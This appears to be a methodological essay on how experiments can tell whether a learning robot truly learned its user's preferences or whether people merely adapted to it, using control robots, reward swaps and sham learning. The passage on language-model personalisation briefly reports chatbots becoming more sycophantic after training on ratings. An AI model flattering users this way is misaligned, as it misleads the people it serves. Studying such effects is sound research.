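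The carryover assumption might fail if, for example, people judge the second condition by comparing it with the first. Eggers and colleagues think this happened with the two faces in their study. As a partial check, a random subgroup could stack however they like in the second period. Their ratings of B should match those from people who met B first, and a mismatch would suggest carryover.

Imai and colleagues avoid carryover in an example about hiring. Researchers want to know how employers would treat real Black applicants if their names sounded white but nothing else changed. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice, so the researchers send the two versions to different employers, matched at random. Similarly, one person could stack the plates for A and another could judge what B does with them. This removes carryover but gives up the within-person comparison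 that let the crossover use fewer participants.

Stacking is also an unusually convenient mediator because someone else can do it, whereas nobody can directly set the owner's taste in glasses. For mediators that can't be set directly, Imai and colleagues suggest randomly encouraging some people towards the mediator value they had in the first period. This method yields results only for people who respond to the encouragement. They illustrate it with a survey on immigration by Hainmueller and Hiscox, who asked the same people about high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants two weeks apart and found little carryover. A two-week gap probably wouldn't limit carryover as well after a month of living with a robot.

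Beliefs may be easier to study. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) study how voters infer a political candidate's party from facts such as race. Asking people what they believe might change how they then vote, so one group guesses the party and a separate group chooses between candidates whose party is stated. A robot study could likewise ask some people to guess whether a robot had learned from its user, and ask others to rate the robot after being told that it had or had not. This design still requires strong assumptions about mediation, but it doesn't require measuring anyone twice.

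Skill remains a problem because a person who has practised with A carries that skill over to B and keeps learning while she uses B.

### Accommodation within a period

In a four-sequence crossover, carryover is accommodation that lasts into the next session. Accommodation that builds up before the first rating is part of that rating, and later sessions cannot remove it.

Suppose robots A and B use rewards that are equally wrong, and newcomers rate both at 3.0 on first contact. A's mistakes are regular, so people soon learn to work around them and rate it 5.0 after an hour. B's mistakes are harder to predict, and its rating reaches only 4.0. The first-period difference of 1.0 is an unbiased estimate of how an hour with A affects ratings compared with an hour with B, and it would still be unbiased with perfect washout and no carryover. But the whole difference comes from people's accommodation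 to the robots.

An early rating, taken before people have had time to adapt, would detect this case. But people who taught A have already adapted to it before the rating, and ten minutes is an arbitrary point in a process that can be slow. Mastering an exoskeleton, for example, can take 109 minutes. A crossover shows how much of the first session carries over into the second. To measure how much people would have improved within a session anyway, researchers need a control group that gets the same practice with a robot that never learns from them.

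## Control robots that run a fixed reward

In a study with a fixed-reward control robot, some participants use the learning robot, and others use, in the same way, a robot that is identical except that its reward never changes in response to them. For the dishwasher, a coin toss would decide which robot each household gets. Every household would correct its robot for a month and then rate it.

Suppose the learning robot's average rating rises from 3.0 to 5.5. If the fixed robot's rating also rises from 3.0 to 5.5, the learning robot's gain is no evidence that it learned correctly, because owners came to like a robot that learned nothing equally well. If the fixed robot's rating rises only to 4.5, then practice, expectation and time account for 1.5 points of the learning robot's gain, and its new reward accounts for the other 1.0.

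The control group supplies a rating that a before-and-after study lacks, Y(r₀, h₁, b₁), from people who have gained experience while the reward stayed the same. The learning robot's rise then splits into two parts:

The total change, Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₀, h₀, b₀), is the sum of two differences. The first, Y(r₀, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₀, h₀, b₀), is the rise with the fixed robot (1.5). The second, Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₀, h₁, b₁), is the effect of the new reward as experienced users rate it (1.0).

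Comparing a learning robot with a fixed-reward robot separates reward learning from human accommodation only if both groups have the same exposure to their robot and the same belief about whether it is learning. Experimenters can equalise the hours and the number of corrections, but only one group practises with a robot that changes. Equalising belief may require telling the control group that their robot is learning too.

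A fixed robot also reveals trends that lower ratings. Eggers and colleagues found that people rated the second robot they met about half a point below the first. If a fixed robot's rating slips from 4.0 to 3.5 as its novelty fades, a learning robot that stays at 4.0 has gained half a point relative to it, which a before-and-after study would miss.

### Frozen, generic and arbitrary rewards

The choice of reward for the control robot determines what the comparison measures. Experimenters can freeze the robot at the learning robot's starting reward, r₀. They can also use one generic reward, r_g, for every user, such as the average of the rewards inferred for earlier users, or pick an arbitrary reward, r_a, for example by drawing the weights at random. The table gives invented ratings for each control and for a learning robot whose ratings again rise from 3.0 to 5.5.

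| Control reward | First rating | Rating after a month | Learner's final lead | What the lead estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r₀, h₁, b₁): the value of everything the robot learned |
| Generic | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r_g, h₁, b₁): the gain over a good default |
| Arbitrary | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 | Y(r₁, h₁, b₁) − Y(r_a, h₁, b₁): the gain over chance |

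The learner's lead over a frozen robot includes improvements that any user would want. A robot that learns from its owner's corrections not to drop plates has improved without learning anything about her in particular. The generic robot already handles plates well, so comparing the learner with it measures only the learner's further improvement. In this example, a good default would have supplied 0.7 of the learner's 1.0-point gain.

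A control robot with an arbitrary reward is a weak test of the learner, but it is useful for measuring how far people will accommodate to a robot whose reward has no merit. The 1.4-point rise in the table can't be due to the quality of the reward, which was random and stayed the same.

The learner's gain in score can be fairly compared only with the frozen robot's, because those two start from the same reward. The generic robot gains 0.8 points in a month, against the learner's 2.5, because newcomers liked it from the beginning. Subtracting the generic robot's gain from the learner's would give the learner an advantage of 1.7 points, when it finishes only 0.3 points ahead.

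A learned reward may outperform even a good generic reward because it suits everybody better, not because it matches the particular user. Checking for this requires a different control, the reward that the robot inferred for another person.

### Ten hours of walking in an exoskeleton

An experiment on walking gives the clearest numerical split between the effects of practice and customisation. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, recruited fifteen healthy young adults who had never worn an exoskeleton. Each walked on a treadmill in motorised ankle exoskeletons that helped the foot push off the ground. Four numbers defined the assistance: its peak strength, when in the stride it peaked, how long it took to build up, and how long it took to fade.

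The outcome was the energy people spent walking, which the researchers calculated from the gases in their breath. They compared it with the energy people spent walking in the same device when its motors gave no help. On the first day, everyone tried a generic setting, the average of the settings that had worked best for ten people in a two-day pilot. This setting reduced energy use by 10.0% on average.

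On each of five later days, participants walked for 72 minutes under one of three training regimes and then repeated the tests. In the continued-optimisation group, the device switched to a new setting every two minutes. After every nine settings, an algorithm ranked them by energy use and chose the next batch near the better ones. Each day it resumed from the previous day's result. The re-optimisation group used the same algorithm but restarted it from the same point every day, so the settings stayed more varied and had only 72 minutes to improve each day.

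The static group walked with the generic setting the whole time. A sound still played every two minutes, as if the setting had changed, and participants did not know which group they were in.

| Training group (five people each) | Energy saved with the generic setting | Energy saved with the customised setting |
|---|---|---|
| Continued optimisation | 30.6% | 39.3% |
| Static | 28.2% | not applicable |
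| Re-optimisation | 17.5% | 11.6% |

The 39.3% saving in the continued-optimisation group has three parts. The generic setting saved novices 10.0%. The same setting saved 30.6% once people had practised, so training added 20.6 points. Customisation added the last 8.7 points. Poggensee and Collins conclude that training contributed about half of the benefit and customisation about a quarter.

If the researchers had left the generic setting out of the final tests, they would have had only two numbers, 10.0% from novices with a standard device and 39.3% from the same kind of people with a customised one. The obvious conclusion would have been that customisation caused the whole 29.3-point difference, which is more than three times what it added for trained users.

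The exact split is uncertain because the 10.0% averages all fifteen people, while each later figure averages five. Still, within the continued-optimisation group, savings with the generic setting rose significantly above their first-day level, and the customised setting then saved significantly more than the generic one.

The re-optimisation group shows the opposite risk. After training, its participants saved 11.6% with their customised settings and 17.5% with the generic one, so customisation was 5.9 points worse. Training would have hidden this in a before-and-after study, which might have reported a small benefit from customisation because novices saved only 10.0% with the generic setting.

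This group also gained less from practice than the others. Poggensee and Collins suggest that people who face widely varied settings may settle on one cautious way of walking that works tolerably with all of them. A learning robot can thus affect how well its user learns. The static group controls for both that effect and practice, because its members never used a device that changed.

### What the 8.7 points contain

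The static group finished with 28.2% on the generic setting, close to the continued-optimisation group's 30.6%. Users learned the generic setting about equally well without the device adapting to them.

The static group had 432 minutes of assisted walking and the optimisation groups had 540, mainly because they also tested customised settings. The shortfall probably made little difference to the final figures, since Poggensee and Collins estimate that the static group came close to its lowest energy use after 218 minutes, about halfway through.

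Familiarity is a more serious concern. By the end, the continued-optimisation group had practised mostly with settings close to their customised one and had used the generic setting for only 8 of the 72 minutes in each practice session, so some of the 8.7 points could come from familiarity. The static group, which used the generic setting for all 72 minutes, provides a rough check. If familiarity had a large effect, this group should have done clearly better with the generic setting than the continued-optimisation group, but it did slightly worse. However, varied practice may have taught the continued-optimisation group more per minute, which would hide some of the effect of familiarity.

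The generic setting was an average from pilot participants who had spent only two days in the device and were not yet fully used to it. Its peak torque (turning force) was 0.54 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, while the experts' customised settings averaged 0.68. People benefit from stronger assistance as they gain experience, so the customised settings had an advantage that may have nothing to do with individual differences.

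The customised settings were also alike in some respects. The best moment for peak assistance varied by less than 2% of a stride from person to person. The build-up time varied considerably, but Poggensee and Collins could not tell whether people needed different values or the value hardly mattered. A new generic setting, averaged from the five experts' settings, might have captured a good part of the 8.7 points.

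The experiment did not measure how much energy the experts' customised settings would save novices. In the notation used for ratings, with E for the energy saved and r_c for a customised setting, it measured E(r_g, h₀), E(r_g, h₁) and E(r_c, h₁) but not E(r_c, h₀). Participants at first found even the generic assistance too strong, so a customised setting that saved them 39.3% after ten hours might have saved them less than 10.0% on the first day.

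The best setting therefore changed as the user gained experience, while the algorithm was still searching for it. Peak torque was still increasing when the study ended, and the fitted curve implied that it would take about 1,900 minutes of optimisation to settle. Inferred rewards depend on experience in the same way, so a fixed control can show that a learned reward is better than the original one for experienced users, but not that they would have wanted it as novices.

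### From energy to endorsement

Poggensee and Collins measured participants' energy use but not their preferences, although they mention that many participants disliked the assistance at first and liked it more by the end. Their algorithm had a measurable quantity to reduce, so it did not need to infer what anyone wanted. The experiment shows how to separate the effects of practice and customisation, but the proportions it found for each don't carry over to ratings.

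Exoskeleton researchers use people's preferences in much the same way. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, describes methods that adjust a device to its user based on either energy use or preference feedback. But work on learning preferences often compares learning methods only with each other. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), each person taught a robot with three algorithms, for tasks such as handing over a cup or making a happy gesture. This kind of comparison can identify the algorithm people like best. But if people rate all three highly, it can't show how highly they would have rated a robot that ignored their choices.

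Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, measured accuracy more directly. They collected nine people's opinions of ankle or elbow assistance under varying conditions, such as different walking speeds. Then they tested how well an algorithm could reconstruct each person's preferences from only five settings per condition. For the ankle, sharing information between similar conditions raised the reconstruction's average correlation with the full-data estimate from 0.644 to 0.720. But both estimates came from the same person in the same experiment, so if using the device had altered that person's preferences, both could reflect the change. Baek and colleagues say the benefit for people using a device as it learns remains to be established.

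A museum study offers evidence that endorsement can rise without any learning by the robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people walk with a suitcase-shaped guide robot in three weekly sessions. When something blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask people to move or help. The robot had the same functions every week. Participants' individual rates of leaving the talking to the robot averaged 48% in the first week and 77% in each of the next two.

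One participant went from 20% to 100%, while another rose from 0% to 57% and then dropped to 13%. The obstacles and crowds also differed between weeks, so accommodation may not explain all of the change. But choosing to let the robot speak is a form of endorsement, so if the robot had been updating its reward from participants' choices, its designers could easily have taken the same increase as a sign that it was learning when to speak.

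### A wearable hand that stays the same

Skill with a fixed robot can improve very quickly. In *One Body, Two Minds* (Koczy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 44 people wore a robotic hand on their left forearm and used it together with their own right hand. The robotic hand closed by itself when the wearer brought it near an object it recognised. The wearer then nodded to operate the tool and shook their head to release it. Participants drilled a hole, lit candles, scooped ice cream, sprayed and wiped a board, and measured the temperature of a cup of water.

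The researchers trained three grasping policies before the experiment, using different backgrounds in the training images, and kept them fixed throughout. After 5 to 10 minutes of practice, each participant did the full set of tasks three times, once with each policy. The order was approximately balanced across participants, so the policies had nearly equal shares of early and late trials.

Average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. The improvement was about as large among the 26 people whose success rate never fell from one trial to the next, so it was not just a result of people giving up sooner. The largest difference in average time between policies was 31 seconds, which was not statistically significant, while the difference between the first and last trials was 71 seconds. If a hand that updated its policy after each trial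 had become 23% faster over the same three trials, the speedup would not have been evidence that the updates helped.

None of the hands in the experiment learned, and nobody used the same policy for all three trials. The experiment therefore shows how much people improve with this type of hand and with the tasks, rather than how they adapt to one policy. Four more experienced users later practised with a single policy and reached an average best time of 58 seconds. They competed with each other, shared tricks and could restart after a mistake, so their times aren't comparable with the novices'. Still, their times suggest that the novices were far from the limit of what people could learn when their improvement levelled off between the second and third trials.

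Acceptance averaged 5.48 out of 7, but Koczy and colleagues asked about it only at the end, so changes in that rating can't be examined. They also asked which policy was best overall. Of the 43 people who chose one, 22 picked the policy from their last trial, 13 the one from the middle trial and 8 the one from the first. This preference for the latest policy did not decide the result because the order varied. Two policies got 16 votes each and the other got 11.

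### Adaptive robots tested against fixed ones

In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) tested learning and fixed robots in the same experiment. Thirty-two people worked with a robot arm to mix paint and apply it to an object. The arm could learn where each person tended to move and how long they took, and use this to plan the next round. The researchers tested four versions of the arm, which learned about movement, timing, both or neither.

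Participants practised until they performed consistently, usually after five to eight rounds, and then did seven rounds with each version in a balanced order, so they had equal exposure to the fixed and adaptive versions. Learning about movement reduced the penalty that the planner assigned to getting too close to the person, and learning about timing reduced the penalty related to delays. Participants ranked the versions that learned about movement significantly higher and were less inclined to say that those versions got in their way.

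This is good evidence that people preferred the adaptive arm for a reason other than practice. But the arm learned a model of the person's behaviour, not a reward. It used the same trade-off between working quickly and keeping its distance for every participant, even though some seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by. Cuellar and colleagues suggest learning that trade-off in future work.

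The experimenters also assigned the habits that the robot had to learn. During training, they had half the participants secure the object with the left hand and half with the right, and half paint quickly and half slowly. They therefore knew what the robot should learn about each person, which is rare in research on personalisation. Assigning the habits may also have limited accommodation to the fixed-reward robot. Without an assigned hand, someone who kept finding the robot in her way might switch hands, which would improve that robot's ranking.

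Participants' beliefs about the robot were harder to match across conditions than their exposure to it. People agreed more strongly that the robot had improved over time when it learned about their movements. They may have ranked the learning versions higher because those versions worked better, because they liked seeing a robot improve, or both.

*StretchBot* (Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues, 2026) is a three-person pilot in which a scripted robotic coach got better ratings than an adaptive one on several measures. Each person did two stretching sessions of 8 to 10 minutes, in random order with a two-minute break. In one session the coach followed a script. In the other, it used a language model to respond to what the person said and to objects in the room, for example by pointing out a water bottle to someone who was tired.

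| Average rating out of 5 | Scripted coach | Adaptive coach |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Comfort | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Naturalness | 3.33 | 3.00 |

Two of the three participants preferred the scripted coach. Three people are too few to establish which coach is better, and the adaptive coach responded to the current situation rather than learning a lasting reward. The pilot is still a useful warning that people can notice a robot's adaptation without liking it.

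The sessions were similar in length, but the adaptive coach interrupted with extra prompts and sometimes took 3 to 10 seconds to reply. Users may have disliked the waiting rather than the advice. A better-matched control would give the scripted coach the same number of prompts and the same delays, so that the two coaches differed only in the reasons for their actions.

### Weak controls and strong ones

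A learning robot can look good because the fixed control suits its users poorly. In the painting study, the arm began with a model based on other people's movements. Half the participants used their right hand and half used their left, so no single default could suit everyone. In a workshop where nearly everyone used their right hand, a fixed arm set up for right-handers would have been much harder for the same learning method to beat.

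A strong control has the opposite problem, because it leaves little for the learner to improve. Luciani and colleagues found no significant overall preference for a personalised walking pattern over an average one, but the two patterns were about equally accurate. In tests on the walkers in their database, the mean error in knee angle was 5.8 degrees for the personalised pattern and 6.4 for the average pattern. For bending at the hip, the average pattern was closer, at 7.0 degrees against 7.6. Participants also reported more physical strain with the personalised pattern. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people would like a pattern that matched their own walk.

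The arbitrary control, a pattern from a randomly chosen walker, produced noticeably larger forces at the knee than the standard pattern, but ratings of comfort and naturalness showed no clear difference between the two. Two minutes may be too short for people to feel such differences, or the stiff machine may be too intrusive. Researchers can check for this in advance by measuring how much the robots' behaviour differs and testing whether a newcomer can tell them apart. If a newcomer can't, equal ratings are not evidence about which reward is right.

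### Different speeds and different effort

People can practise for the same number of hours and still not adapt equally. Poggensee and Collins modelled energy use under the generic setting as a + a₀e^(−ωt), where t is minutes of assisted walking, a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is the initial excess and ω determines how fast that excess disappears. They counted people as experts once the curve came within 5% of a. The continued-optimisation group reached that point after an estimated 131 minutes, compared with 218 for the static group, although both groups settled at nearly the same level.

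Ratings could behave in the same way. Suppose a learning robot and a fixed robot both start with a rating of 3.0 and end up at 5.0, but people adapt three times faster to the learning robot. If the learning robot's rating covers 63% of that distance in the first week, it will be about 4.3 when the fixed robot's is 3.6. A one-week study would find the learning robot ahead by 0.7 points, but after twelve weeks the two ratings would be almost identical.

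Experimenters can avoid this mistake by taking repeated ratings until both curves flatten, but that can take longer than a study lasts. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, older adults walked faster and used less energy with optimised assistance, but they were still trying out ways of moving when the study ended. Experimenters can also analyse only people who have finished adapting. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* did this with the data from Poggensee and Collins, using only the final day of tests from the static and continued-optimisation groups. This makes the comparison between experts cleaner but leaves out the re-optimisation group, in which the learning device seems to have prevented people from becoming experts.

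People may also put more effort into accommodating a fixed robot because it does not accommodate them. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments from 26 people who tried two versions of a feeding robot without knowing which was which. One version adjusted its speed and how close it came in response to the person's facial expressions and movements, and the other did not. With the fixed version, one participant reported "putting in all the effort" and another described trying too hard to stay coordinated with the robot.

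Equal ratings for a fixed robot and a learning robot don't show that the learning robot failed to learn. Suppose the owner of a fixed dishwasher robot learns to stack plates at the angle it can handle, and her rating of it rises from 3 to 5. The owner of a learning robot never changes how she stacks, because her robot learns to pick up plates at any angle, and her rating also rises from 3 to 5. Since both ratings rose equally, the rise can't be used as evidence of correct learning, even though the learning robot did learn something right. The difference would appear if both robots had to load a heap of plates that neither owner had arranged.

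## Blinded reward swaps and sham learning

A reward swap tests whether a robot learned something specific to its user, and not only what anybody would like. Each person rates behaviour based on the reward inferred for them and behaviour based on the reward inferred for someone else. In a blinded swap, they don't know which is which.

Suppose Ana and Ben each train a dishwasher robot. A week later, each watches both robots load the same plates, with the robots unlabeled and shown in random order. The table shows invented ratings.

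| Rater | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Ana prefers her own robot by 1.5 points, but Ben also prefers Ana's, by 0.5. Her reward may be better all round because she gave cleaner corrections. Averaged over the two raters, the match effect is

½[(5.5 − 4.0) + (3.5 − 4.0)] = 0.5.

Ana and her neighbour Ben both rate the robot that uses Ana's reward, so the reward's general quality cancels out when we compare people's ratings of their own rewards with their ratings of their neighbour's. Ben's harshness also cancels out, because he rates both robots. On average, the two rewards score half a point higher with the people who trained them than with their neighbours.

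Comparison with a generic control would not have separated personal fit from general quality. If Ana rates a generic robot 4.0 and Ben rates it 3.0, the learned rewards score 1.5 and 0.5 higher, or 1.0 on average. Half of that lead comes from personal fit and half from quality that anyone would appreciate.

The cancellation works only if both raters add the same number of points for better all-round loading. With two people, this may not hold. With fifty people and partners assigned at random, differences in how people use the scale should roughly average out.

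A yoked control applies the same idea during training. Ben corrects his robot as usual, but instead of learning from his corrections, it makes the changes that Ana's robot made, at the same times. Unlike a fixed-reward robot, Ben's robot changes as much as Ana's, and Ana and Ben each rate the robot they practised with. The weakness is that Ben may notice that his corrections have no effect.

### When a swap finds no difference

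If Ana and Ben both want the glasses at the back and nothing broken, two perfect robots will learn the same reward. Each owner will rate both robots equally, and the match effect will be zero. It will also be zero if both robots learned nothing about their owners. A swap tests whether a reward is personal, so it can test whether the reward is correct only when the owners want different things.

As with a generic control, experimenters should first measure how differently the rewards make the robot behave, not just compare the weights, since two sets of weights can lead to the same movement. The test is easy to pass if the swap partner has opposite tastes and hard if their tastes are similar. Choosing partners at random gives the average match effect for that group of people.

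A positive match effect doesn't show that the whole reward is right, either. Ana's robot may have learned that she wants the glasses at the front but got everything else wrong. She would still prefer it to Ben's robot if his puts the glasses at the back.

### Swapped profiles in language models

Recent examples of swaps come mainly from language models, where the experimenter often needs only to change some text. Many chatbots adapt to a user by first reading a profile, a short description of that person. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised dialogue, tested whether the profile has to belong to the right person. An evaluator compared replies written with and without the user's profile. It preferred the profile-free reply in 62.5% of comparisons when it had not seen the profile, and in 54.8% after seeing the true one. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so that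 part of the shift depended on the profile being the right one.

The evaluator still preferred the profile-free reply more often than not, even with the true profile in view. Personalisation had made the replies fit the profile but had also made them worse. Most of the assistants also shortened their replies when they had a profile, and the more they shortened them, the less the evaluator liked them. A robot could similarly learn where its owner wants the glasses but become clumsier with the plates.

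Exchanging one user's whole profile for another's changes the subject matter as well as the person, so *Less Is Personal* (2026) adds a control that replaces a user's records with records of similar content from somebody else. The dishwasher robots might need a similar control. If Ben owns only mugs, his robot will handle Ana's wine glasses badly because it has never seen one, regardless of how he likes the dishwasher loaded. Both robots should therefore train on the same crockery before the swap. *Less Is Personal* cautions that even with matched content, its comparisons do not identify a causal effect of the user's identity.

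Experimenters can also include a condition with no profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. It runs the same 3,298 test items with a matched identity, a mismatched identity and no identity. Comparing the mismatched identity with none shows how any user description affects the model, and comparing the matched identity with the mismatched one shows what the right description adds.

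In these designs the rater is often not the person the system adapted to. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by recruiting 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. It had each person talk to four models under labels such as "Model A". One model had learned from that person's own earlier ratings, one had learned from everybody's pooled ratings, one was an off-the-shelf model, and one received a description of the person. People preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but the personally trained model did only marginally better than the pooled one.

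This is a strong design for separating learning from accommodation. The earlier ratings were of other models, so nobody had practised with the model trained on them, and the labels didn't reveal which model was which. However, the pooled model is a demanding generic control, not a swap. The experimenters could easily have added a swap by entering another user's identifier, which the personalised model uses to look up what it has learned about that user. Training on ratings also made the models wordier and more sycophantic, which people rewarded. Those traits would largely cancel in a swap, because the other person's version would have them too.

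Without a swap or a strong generic control, a preference for personalised behaviour is hard to interpret. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people chose a personalised assistant's reply over a generic one in 62% of comparisons. They also favoured replies that asked before acting, which many people would like from any assistant.

A robot-arm study, *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024), came close to a reward-swap design. Participants compared pairs of filmed movements, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person. Participants then tried the original arm and two versions personalised by different methods, in random order. Both methods raised ratings of personalisation, but only one raised ratings of satisfaction. The other left satisfaction about the same as with the original arm. Letting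 each participant also try an arm trained for somebody else would have tested whether the improvement in satisfaction depended on training the arm on that participant's own preferences.

### Fifteen drivers and their own driving

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), people rated their own driving and someone else's without knowing that either was in the experiment. Fifteen students practised in a driving simulator and then drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 manoeuvres, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. They returned on a later date to ride as passengers in simulated autonomous cars, which repeated six of the manoeuvres in four styles. These were the participant's own recorded driving, another participant's, and two styles the researchers had recorded themselves, one aggressive and one defensive.

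After riding in all four cars, participants rated each on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored every style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

In a pilot, participants recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks. One remembered stopping at a junction because "I pressed the brake too early. The brake was tight." To disguise people's driving, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble in the recordings. They kept the route and traffic conditions but changed the scenery and the look of the other cars. They also used only some of the manoeuvres, put them in a new order, shuffled the four styles and never mentioned "driving style" to participants.

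Participants preferred a driving style significantly more defensive than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, which combined the six manoeuvres. The preference varied by task. It was significant in only two, and in another the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The overall test also treats repeated choices by 15 people as about 60 independent observations, so the p-value probably overstates how certain the result is.

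People's beliefs about their own driving predicted their preferences much better than their actual driving did. The defensiveness of the style they thought was most like their own correlated at .86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only .40 with that of their real style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was their own, and 46% to 67% failed to identify their real one. One participant complained that a car replaying that participant's own driving had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

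The .86 could arise because people like a style they think is theirs, or because they assume that a style they like must be theirs. Basu and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they did not vary what people believed about whose style it was.

Many of these participants would have been disappointed by a car that copied their driving perfectly and pleased by one that drove more cautiously than they do, even though the cautious car would have got their driving wrong. So when someone rates a car highly because it "drives like me", the car may not actually drive like them.

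This was not a complete reward swap, because the cars replayed recordings instead of optimising a reward inferred from them. A method that infers a reward might have treated late braking as a mistake and left it out, or exaggerated a habit that the driver barely had. Basu and colleagues also analysed preferences by defensiveness and did not report how people rated their own driving against the other participant's, the comparison needed to measure a match effect.

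Later research on automated driving has not settled whether drivers prefer a style like their own. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites studies in which they do and others in which they all prefer a more defensive style. It also notes that researchers usually test personalised driving by how well it copies the driver, rather than by whether the driver is satisfied. It favours collecting feedback while the system is driving, so that the car learns how people want to be driven.

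### Help from an AI that was not there

A swap changes the reward and keeps the label constant. In sham learning, researchers instead keep the robot's behaviour constant and tell people that it has learned from them when it has not. This works like a placebo, so any rise in ratings comes from belief alone.

In an early demonstration, Denisova and Cairns told video game players that a game was adapting its difficulty to them when it was not, and these players found the game more immersive. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the same idea with software that supposedly helps people perform a task. They recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their errors, a second that it would do so based on stress it read through the webcam,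 and a third that nothing would adapt. Everyone actually got the same puzzles in random order, and no AI was involved.

After exclusions, 255 people remained. Those who heard about the error-based AI had higher expectations of their own performance than the group without an AI (r = .24, where .1 is usually considered small, .3 medium and .5 large). Afterwards, they also judged their performance more favourably (r = .17), although they had solved no more puzzles. The webcam story had no significant effect on either judgement. Both sham groups agreed more than the group without an AI that the puzzles had adapted well to them (4.30 and 4.00 out of 7, against 3.54).

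Kosch and colleagues then recruited 100 people to solve puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI, in balanced order, and analysed data from 75 of them. The effect was much larger this time. Judgements of performance averaged 4.31 out of 7 with the sham AI and 2.93 without it, across ratings made before and after the puzzles. For the ratings made after the puzzles, the effect size was r = .45. People solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the sham AI and 60.8% without it.

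People who try a robot with and without its advertised learning feature can easily guess which version the experimenter hopes will win, and they may rate that version higher out of politeness. This could account for part of even an impressive result, such as a gap of 1.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The effect is not universal. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 people to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They described it once as ordinary, once as having predictive AI and once as responding to signals from the body. Expected performance was 3.61 out of 7 for the ordinary mouse and about 5.6 for each AI version. After using them, people did not rate the AI versions as significantly more usable or less tiring, and the version that supposedly sensed body signals had the lowest average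 usability score. In interviews, many participants still described the predictive mouse as smoother or faster. Familiarity with how a mouse should feel may have kept the ratings steady, but few people are that familiar with household robots.

### Telling people that the AI is bad

If expecting help raises ratings, experimenters might try to cancel the effect by lowering expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried this with 64 people who identified letters flashed on a screen. They told about half that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the rest that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone then did the task with the AI supposedly on and supposedly off, though there was no AI.

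The negative description made little difference. Participants estimated that they got about 142 of 200 answers correct with the AI on and 130 with it off, averaging their estimates from before and after the task. They were also slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%) with it on. Nearly all the usability ratings were similar under the two descriptions.

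Some people may not have taken in the warning, so Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 95 more people online and made about half of them answer questions about it correctly before going on. Those people no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall.

Participants may keep their own ideas about what robots do, so an experimenter who tells them that a robot has not learned from them can't assume they believe it. A study that varies participants' beliefs also has to measure those beliefs.

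### A pain machine "personalised" to its user

The belief that matters most in reward learning is a person's belief that the system has adapted to them, which is more specific than a belief in AI. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) isolated this belief in a randomised trial with a fake pain-relief machine.

Participants gave a saliva sample for a supposed genetic test and wore electrodes for a supposed skin test. The experimenter told one group that the results would be used to personalise the machine, and turned its dials to match. The experimenter told the other group that the tests were to check their eligibility and that the machine worked in general. Both groups received roughly 300 words of explanation, so they got similar amounts of attention.

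An assistant who did not know which story each person had heard then applied painful heat to the person's forearm with the machine on and off. At first the assistant secretly used less heat when the machine was on, so that it seemed to work. In the later test, the heat was the same either way. Among the 85 people in the main study, those with the "personalised" machine reported 11% less pain when it was on, compared with 3% less in the control group. The standardised effect was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36). Unpleasantness fell by 16%, compared with 3% in the control group. A pilot with 17 people had found larger reductions in pain, 38% compared with 19%.

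The effect is small, and the experiment was about pain, not robots. It still resembles the case of a trained robot, because the control group also thought their machine was effective, just not that it was tuned to them. Using an assistant who didn't know the story also made politeness a less likely explanation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much relief they expected, so Sandra and colleagues could not say how the story produced the effect. One of the journal's reviewers suggested that the personal feedback might have made the experimenters seem friendlier or improved people's mood.

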